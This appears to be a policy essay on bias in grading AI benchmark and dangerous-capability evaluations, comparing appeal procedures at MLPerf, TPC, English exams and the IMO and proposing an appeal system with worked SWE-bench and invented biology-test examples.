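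The first perfect AI scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) came in 2026. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported 42 points for a model from RedNote, the Chinese company also known as Xiaohongshu. The company said it had submitted the solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Huawei also announced a perfect score, and an investor at Menlo Ventures reported one for each of four other models. InternetUA's Ukrainian report, *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), names no grader for those five. All six scores may be right, but only RedNote's came with a claim of official grading, which the company made itself.

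### Bias without dishonesty

People look harder for mistakes in results that disappoint them. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's low score "puzzled" its staff, and they found a real problem. They had traced low scores on another benchmark to a similar cause. An unexpectedly high score is less likely to be investigated as thoroughly. If a company investigates only low scores, its published results will be too high on average, even if each correction is justified.

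Reporting the best of several runs has a similar effect. In its announcement, OpenAI says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". If six settings were equally good and random variation gave each run a standard deviation of two points, the best of the six scores would be about 2.5 points too high on average. On a test of dangerous capabilities, reporting the highest score is cautious because it tends to overstate the danger.

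Audits can be biased too. Suppose graders record 400 passes and 100 failures on a 500-item ability test, and 5% of each group is wrong. Then 20 passes should be failures and five failures should be passes, so the correct score is 385 out of 500, or 77%. An auditor who checks only the failures will find the five mistakes that hurt the model and none of the 20 that helped it. The table also shows a danger test with 100 recorded passes, 400 recorded failures and the same error rates.

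| What the auditor checks | Ability test | Danger test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 20% |
| Failures only | 81% | 24% |
| Passes only | 76% | 19% |
| Everything | 77% | 23% |

Checking only failures can never lower a score. On the ability test it moves the score further from the truth, even though every correction is right. More generally, if *r* is the recorded pass rate and *e* is the share of wrong grades among both passes and failures, a full audit changes the score by

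$$e(1-2r)$$

A full audit therefore lowers the score whenever the model passed more than half the items. On the danger test, a developer would be more tempted to recheck the alarming passes than the failures. That would lower the score from 20% to 19%, although the correct score is 23%.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that its model had often failed. The Yale-led physics audit did the same, even though its physicists weren't selling a model. Failures are a natural place to look for a broken test. An auditor who can't check everything can still check a random sample of the passes. If a model has 400 passes and 5 out of 100 sampled are wrong, then about 20 of the 400 are probably wrong, though the margin of error is wide.

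### Conflicts among outsiders

Independent evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only when OpenAI unveiled o3. The model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI's contract had kept it from disclosing the arrangement even to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Even without training on them, a company could use them to choose between versions of a model. Epoch AI admitted that it should have insisted on transparency.

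Epoch AI's later conduct counts in its favor. It published lower scores for o3 and o3-mini than OpenAI had, and arranged to withhold some problems from OpenAI so that it could test the company's models independently. But the announcement of Astra included admiring quotations from staff at both Epoch AI and ARC Prize. It is awkward for graders to appear in a developer's advertisement, though the quotations don't show that either organization graded unfairly.

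An independent grade can also mislead if the developer submits a different model from the one it sells. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported scores of 75.7% and 87.5% for an early o3, with the higher score using 172 times as much computing power as the lower. OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the o3 it released was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

In 2025, critics objected that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers, let developers test several private versions of a model before release. By Arena's account, they claimed that this could raise a score by more than 100 points and that large companies got preferential treatment. Arena replied that the 100 points came from a simulation with arbitrary assumptions. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new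 votes arrived. It also said that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Still, Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Arena is right that picking a better version of a model isn't a grading error. Only the part of the gain that comes from luck is bias, and new votes will remove it only if they are for the version that the developer releases. Meta denied reports that it had inflated Llama 4's results by testing an internal version, but Forlini notes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them. Epoch AI's GPQA comparison could not have detected this, because it tested a different benchmark.

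### Missing evidence on danger scores

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores that developers want to be high. To test for bias in danger scores, a developer and an outside evaluator could grade the same runs of an unrestricted model without seeing each other's grades, then publish both sets.

The evidence on whether developers grade tests of dangerous abilities in their own favour is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic have ruled against their own models, while METR found that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how far AI had sped up its research. These rulings were about whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they are weak evidence of how developers grade individual answers. OpenAI's ruling against Astra on hacking is also limited evidence of impartiality, because customers will pay for that ability. Developers would be more tempted to mark answers strictly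 on a test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen, because a high score would bring restrictions and few sales.

An outsider such as SecureBio could start by regrading 100 randomly chosen answers that a developer had marked as failures on such a test. If it found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the developer's failing grades were wrong.

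## How an appeal could work

If SecureBio found that some failing grades in such a sample were wrong, the developer would not have to change anything, because none of the three frameworks described earlier includes a way to appeal a grade. Other fields have appeal rules detailed enough to borrow from. Computer makers dispute each other's benchmark results, schools dispute exam marks, and national teams dispute points at the IMO.

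### Four working procedures

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks for how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Every company that enters must review at least one other entry. A company that thinks a competitor broke the rules has one week to object, and it must cite the lines of code and the rule they violate. The competitor replies by the following Monday. A committee decides the easy cases on Tuesday and the hard ones on Thursday, and meets again a week later to settle any argument over whether a fix is good enough. In the 2022 calendar, publication came only 26 days after submission.

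The committee looks for "grudging consensus" before it votes. If that fails, each entrant gets one vote, even on its own entry. According to the rules, this balances interests because competitors sit on the committee too. If the vote is tied and no neutral official will break it, a random number generator does. After publication, any member of MLCommons, the organization behind MLPerf, can still object. At least four chairs screen the objection, and if they accept it, an investigator with no conflict of interest writes a brief report that includes the other side's response.

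The Transaction Processing Performance Council runs benchmarks for business computer systems such as databases. Under the policies of TPC (2024), a result normally goes public first, and members then have 60 days to challenge it. The company that submitted the result can advertise it in the meantime, but can't avoid a challenge by withdrawing it. The company has seven days to answer a challenge. If the answer doesn't satisfy the challenger, a technical board of representatives from seven members hears both sides and makes a recommendation, and the full council votes. The council removes a non-compliant result, but a result with an "insignificant deviation" stays on the list with a statement of the fault and the size of its effect.

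Exams in England are the closest parallel to the disputes over expert judgment. A school can ask the exam board for a review, but a student can't. According to one school's *Post Results Services and Appeals Policy* (2026), the board has 10 days to check for unmarked parts and addition errors, and 20 days to review the marking itself, or 15 for a priority request.

The *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* from Ofqual, England's exam regulator, tells reviewers to change a mark only if they find a marking error. A reviewer first checks for administrative errors, such as an unmarked answer. If marking the question requires no judgment, the reviewer checks that the mark is correct. If it does require judgment, the reviewer asks whether a trained examiner could reasonably have given the original mark. If so, the mark stands, even if the reviewer would have chosen another. Ofqual argues that changing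 reasonable marks would give only the students who asked for a review a second chance at a better mark.

Reviewers have found this standard hard to follow. Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers marking changes* reports that the number of grades changed on review in GCSEs, the exams most students take at 16, rose by 52% in a year, to 73,840. An Ofqual official then said reviewers should correct errors and not give pupils the benefit of the doubt. Ofqual later moved to fine the exam board Pearson over its reviews from 2016 to 2019.

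At the IMO, the leader of each national team proposes marks for the team's students and then meets the coordinators, who are graders appointed by the organizers. Both sides use the student's script and the marking scheme to try to agree on a score. If they can't, the leader can take the case to the captain in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury of team leaders.

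| | MLPerf | TPC | Exams in England | IMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Entrants; any MLCommons member after publication | Members | Schools and colleges | The student's team leader |
| Deadline | One week after submission | Usually 60 days after publication | A date the exam boards set each year | Before the jury approves the scores |
| Evidence | Lines of code and the rule they break | The clause violated, argued at a hearing | The student's answers and the mark scheme | The student's script and the marking scheme |
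| Who rules | Entrants, by consensus or vote | The council, on a technical board's advice | A trained reviewer with no personal interest | Leader and coordinators, by agreement |
| Further appeal | A complaint after publication | None; the council's vote is binding | To the exam board, then to Ofqual on procedure | To the problem captain, chief coordinator and jury |

Competitors at MLPerf and TPC have good reason to challenge a score that is too high, but schools have little reason to challenge a mark that is too generous. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) shows that about 24% of the GCSE grades that schools challenged that summer went up and fewer than 0.1% went down. Schools most often challenged a grade 3, one below the grade 4 that matters for further study and skilled jobs. If only developers could appeal the results of AI evaluations, scores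 that are too high would also tend to go unchallenged.

### Ruling on one disputed point

*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on 50 physics research problems, shows how to limit what goes to appeal. Each attempt gets a score out of 10, made up of 20 half-point criteria, and a separate level from 0 to 4 for how fully it answers the research question. An AI judge grades the attempt, and a targeted review checks the decisions that matter most. An adjudicator steps in only if a remaining disagreement could change the score, the level or whether the run counts.

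The adjudicator receives the precise question in dispute, the relevant evidence, the task, the full rubric and both earlier assessments. It rules only on the decisions affected by the dispute, so everything uncontested stands. It must give its reasons, and if the evidence doesn't show whether something is a valid alternative or a real mistake, it must record the uncertainty.

The adjudicator would not be allowed to average the grades. On a problem about electrons leaving an atom in a laser field, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.5 out of 10 but reached only level 3. One of its own checks had flagged a field of 0.08 atomic units, above a warning level of 0.0625, and its report left the warning unresolved. Suppose a reviewer had thought the attempt deserved level 4. Averaging would give 3.5, which isn't a level on the scale and which neither grader thinks is right. The adjudicator would instead ask whether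 the unresolved warning undermined the conclusion, which is a question a physicist can answer.

The choice of adjudicator is less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol graded at every stage, although it was also one of the seven models tested and came second. A model that adjudicates its own grades may well repeat its mistakes. Five physics-trained experts checked a selection of the decisions on individual criteria and agreed with the AI on 81.8% of them, and on 75.9% of those linked to the levels. The procedure is worth borrowing, but with a different grader at each stage.

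### A procedure for AI evaluations

The procedure below combines these parts. Nobody runs it, and its time limits and panel sizes are only illustrative. It assumes that the benchmark maintainer, or the company that ran the danger test, has agreed in advance to accept the rulings.

The developer of a tested model, any other developer with a score on the same test, and anyone who graded the test may object to a grade. A public challenger may also object. This is an independent office that has access to confidential results and looks for danger scores that are too low. Anyone else can send evidence to the challenger.

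**Grounds.** An objector must show one of four things:

- The answer key, the test or the grading software is wrong.
- The graders departed from the published rules.
- No competent grader could have given the grade.
- A grader had an undisclosed interest in the result.

As at MLPerf, an objection must identify the exact fault and include the evidence. It isn't enough that another competent grader might have been more generous. Allowing appeals over faulty answer keys departs from the English system, in which Ofqual generally expects exam boards to fix a bad mark scheme outside the appeals process. Appeals in AI evaluations have to cover faulty keys because the key is so often the problem.

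**Time limit.** Everyone with standing has seven days to object after the evaluator gives them the grades and the evidence they are allowed to see. The evaluator then has three days to reply. The first review takes up to four days and the panel up to seven, for a total of 21 days. These deadlines should not apply to a proven error in an answer key. TPC bars most new technical challenges once it has accepted a result, because computer systems soon lose their relevance. AI results stay relevant longer because people keep comparing new models with old ones. Epoch AI made its big correction to FrontierMath more than a year after the benchmark's launch.

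An appeal could begin with a blind review. The reviewer, a qualified grader who had no part in the test, grades the disputed answer along with several undisputed ones, without knowing which model wrote them, who objected or which grade is in dispute. The reviewer then reads the original grade and the objection, and says whether the original grade was wrong or merely different from the reviewer's own. This order keeps the original grade from influencing the reviewer's. If everyone accepts the reviewer's conclusion, the appeal ends there.

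A panel of three specialists would rule on the specific point still in dispute. MLPerf and TPC let companies vote on their own cases because competitors vote too, but that safeguard could fail for danger scores, since every developer might benefit from a ruling that keeps them low. Under Ofqual's stricter test, a reviewer fails if an informed and reasonable observer would think they had a reason to decide other than in good faith. Panel members would declare their employers, investments and collaborations, and anyone who failed the test would step down. Because the field is small, that person could still advise the panel. TPC similarly lets members who can't vote on some disputes join the discussion.

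**Standard for overturning a grade.** The panel corrects a grade if it finds a mistake, or if the grade lies outside the range competent graders could give. If competent graders could reasonably disagree, the panel marks the grade as open. On a leaderboard, an open grade keeps its original value. Like an exam board, a leaderboard needs a single mark, so it may as well keep the original when two marks are equally defensible. In a danger test, the evaluator reports the score twice, once with the open grades counted as passes and once with them counted as fails, because a company looking for danger should want to know that a competent expert would have passed the answer.

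**Equal regrading.** A correction applies to every model with an affected answer, whether or not its developer objected, and to passes as well as failures. The panel also has someone regrade a random sample of undisputed answers, since these may contain errors too. A Tes article on the English figures for 2025 raises this concern about school marks. Reviews changed nearly 40% of the marks they examined, but nobody reviewed the other 97% of marks. The error rate there is probably lower, because schools pick doubtful marks to challenge, but only a random sample would show how much lower.

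The panel would publish a log of appeals. Each entry would give the ground for the appeal, the evidence if it is safe to publish, the panel members' interests, the ruling, any dissent, and the effect on every model's score. MLPerf keeps its deliberations confidential and treats no decision as a precedent. A public log would let developers see how the panel had treated similar cases and help critics spot inconsistent rulings.

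The three kinds of dispute need different versions of these steps.

| | Item dispute | Rule dispute | Threshold dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The answer, the task, and the key or tests | The rule as published, and the runs it affects | All the results, including confidential ones |
| First review | Blind regrading | The reviewer chooses a reading of the rule before seeing what it does to any score | The reviewer writes a conclusion before reading the company's |
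| Reason to overturn | A mistake, or a grade that no competent grader could give | The evaluator broke its published rule, or the rule defeats the purpose of the test | The evidence can't reasonably support the company's finding |
| Remedy | Correct the grade and regrade every model | Apply one rule to every model, and publish the old scores beside the new | Send the finding back for more tests or better reasons |

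A rule dispute also needs a tiebreaker for when the rule is truly ambiguous. TPC tells its auditors to choose the conservative reading, which for a computer maker is the one that makes the result less impressive. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the conservative reading is the one that gives the model the higher score.

### A coding task with a hidden requirement

The Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified would make a simple first case. Its hidden tests import a function by a name that the task never mentions, so a developer's model that fixes the diagrams correctly but gives its function another name would fail.

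On day 3 the developer objects, citing the line in the tests that imports `get_annotation` and attaching the model's code. The maintainer replies that a programmer could have guessed the name from the project's other functions. The reviewer, an engineer with no connection to either side, receives the model's code along with four other solutions, runs it on sample programs and finds that the diagrams are right. The reviewer then reads the hidden tests and the original grade, and concludes that the failing grade was a mistake. The maintainer still disagrees, so the panel considers only whether a competent programmer should have inferred the name from the description and the surrounding code, and unanimously decides that the answer is no.

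The maintainer could fix the task by adding the name to the description, but then every model would have to attempt it again. Rewriting the tests to check the diagrams themselves would avoid this, because the maintainer could run the new tests on every model's saved code. Suppose seven models that had failed now pass, including the objector's closest competitor. One task out of 500 is worth 0.2 percentage points, so the objector's and the competitor's scores both rise by 0.2 points and the gap between them stays the same. Regrading every model therefore makes an appeal less attractive as a way to overtake a competitor.

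A fault this small can still matter when added to others. MLPerf can waive faults that change performance by less than 2%, and TPC usually tolerates them too, but both count the combined effect of all the faults in a result. The faulty tasks OpenAI found make up at least 16% of this benchmark. The maintainer should keep a running total of confirmed faults and audit the whole test once it reaches 2%.

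### A biology score near the line

A biology case would be harder. In the invented troubleshooting test, model B has 53 undisputed passes and ten disputed answers out of 100, and the announced threshold for further testing is 60%. The company now counts all ten disputed answers as failures, reports 53%, and concludes that it has tested enough.

One of the graders who would have passed the answers tells the public challenger, which objects to the grades. A biologist with clearance to read the material grades the ten disputed answers, mixed with ten others, on the company's secure system. The biologist finds that the company's graders were right to fail three of them, because the advice would not have worked. The graders were wrong to fail another four for not mentioning a control sample, because the rubric said that answers could take routine controls for granted. The last three recommend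 changing two things at once, which competent biologists disagree about.

The company disputes the reviewer's findings, but the panel accepts them. It corrects the four mistaken grades and marks the last three as open, which puts the score between 57% and 60%. The panel then has someone check whether the mistake about control samples affected any of the other 90 answers. That mistake had caused two of the 37 undisputed failures, and correcting them raises the range to 59% to 62%.

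The ten disputes over individual items have become a dispute over the threshold. The panel decides whether a score between 59% and 62% can support the conclusion that no further testing is needed, not whether model B is dangerous or whether 60% was a sensible threshold. Given what the company had announced, a score in that range can't support the conclusion, so the panel sends the finding back and the company has to run the extra tests. If the wider check had found nothing and the reviewer had upheld one of the open failures, the range would have been 57% to 59%, and the company's conclusion would have stood.

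Many real threshold disputes would give the panel less to work with than this example, in which the company had published a number. If a threshold is written in words, as CB-1 is, the panel could still reject a finding that ignored important evidence or relied on mistaken grades, but it would have to uphold many findings that half its members would not have reached. In those cases, the dissents in the log may be more useful than the ruling. The panel should also say what evidence would settle the question. Mao and colleagues require something similar of a grader who decides that an agent hasn't properly validated its conclusion.

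### Secrecy and speed

The public log for model B could list the range of scores, the number of corrected grades and the general reason for each correction, and would not need to quote any answers. The reviewer and the panel have to read answers, but the focused procedure limits how many they see. The reviewer saw 20 of the 100. Only the person who checked the rest for the same mistake needed access to all of them, and a single cleared specialist could do that without taking anything out of the building.

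That arrangement lets the company obstruct the appeal, because it controls the building. TPC has a useful rule that if a company doesn't attend its own hearing, the board decides on the information it has. In a danger test, the panel should go further and assume that any evidence the company withholds would have supported the objection. For tests that rely on classified material, such as those on nuclear weapons, the government would have to supply cleared panel members, and they shouldn't come from the agency that did the grading.

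Twenty-one days is quick for an appeal but slow for a company that wants to launch a model. Astra came out two days after OpenAI's final ruling but 27 days after its first ruling, so an appeal that started with the first test results could have finished before the release. The panel would have to exist already. TPC has experts certify certain results before publication. It appoints them to six-month terms, ideally with a substitute ready, and gives them ten business days for each result. If they can't decide, another committee has five more business days.

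Some questions can't be answered in three weeks however much is spent, including whether a model's advice works in a real laboratory. In those cases, the panel can say only that the evidence doesn't support the company's finding. The panel also needs a rule for what happens if it misses its deadline. At TPC, a challenged result stands if the council hasn't voted by its second general meeting after the challenge. In a test of whether a model is dangerous, that rule would reward a company for delay, so an unresolved objection should count against releasing the model for at least a few more weeks.

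### Too many objections, or none

A company could overwhelm the panel with objections to hundreds of grades. Charging for appeals would help a little. According to Ofqual's *Notice of Intention to impose a Monetary Penalty*, Pearson charged schools for reviews unless it found an error that changed the grade. Yet schools in England requested nearly half a million reviews after the summer 2025 exams. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing would hardly notice a fee.

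It would be more effective to group objections that share a fault and let the results of the strongest ones decide what happens to the rest. A developer who thinks the same fault affects 50 tasks would file one objection and list the tasks. A developer with more than 20 separate objections would have to choose the strongest 20. If almost all of those failed, the panel would close the rest, since the developer considered them weaker. If most succeeded, the maintainer would have to audit the whole benchmark, because it would have too many faults for a panel to fix one at a time. A simple cap of 20 would have been a mistake for FrontierMath, where 147 problems turned out to have errors.

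Too few objections would be harder to notice. If a danger score is too low, the developer is unlikely to complain. Competitors might like to see a rival restricted, but they can't read the confidential results and may not want their own models graded more strictly. People outside the industry could suffer the harm, but they lack the evidence and the standing to appeal. The English figures suggest what happens when nobody has a reason to challenge errors in one direction.

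The public challenger is meant to fill this gap. Suppose a researcher finds that a released model can answer a kind of question that the developer reported it almost always failed. The researcher sends the transcripts to the challenger, who can compare them with the private test records. The challenger must either object or explain in writing why not, and the log includes a count of these refusals. A company's employees could use the same process confidentially. MLPerf has a similar process for complaints after publication, but only members can use it.

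A challenger could be timid, short of staff or too friendly with the companies it deals with. It would also need deeper access than OpenAI's current agreements give outside assessors. Someone should therefore regrade the random sample of undisputed grades regardless of the challenger's judgment. On a test for dangerous abilities, the sample should come mostly from attempts graded as failures, because a mistake there would hide such an ability.

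### While the appeal is pending

TPC lets a company advertise a result while it is being challenged. If the technical board finds the result non-compliant, the board and the steering committee can together remove it. This rule is reasonable for scores on ability tests. A disputed leaderboard score can stay up with a notice that it is under appeal, because the worst likely outcome is that somebody buys the wrong model.

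For danger tests, the stricter finding should apply until the panel rules. If the company appeals a finding that its model is dangerous, the restrictions stay in place, as they normally would under US export controls or the EU's AI Act. If the challenger or another objector appeals a finding that a model is safe enough to release, the company delays the release or limits it to trusted testers.

A competitor could abuse this rule to delay a launch. So before any restriction takes effect, a panel member with no stake in the case should have two days to decide whether the alleged mistake is plausible and could change the conclusion. The objection about model B would qualify because ten disputed answers could move its score across the threshold, but an objection to one grade on a test that a model failed by 30 points would not.

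Suspending a model that people already use is more disruptive, as Anthropic's customers found in June, so it should require two panel members to agree that the danger is serious and the mistake probable. If they don't agree, the company could add monitoring during the appeal, which needs less proof because it is less disruptive. Security teams that rely on the model for defense should keep their access where possible.

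An interim restriction should also have an end date. It could last for the 21 days of the appeal, plus another 21 days if the panel publishes its reasons. It would then lapse, unless the company had caused the delay by withholding evidence. A company with a harmless model might lose six weeks of sales, but it could reduce that loss by handing over its grades as soon as it has them, while it is still preparing the launch.
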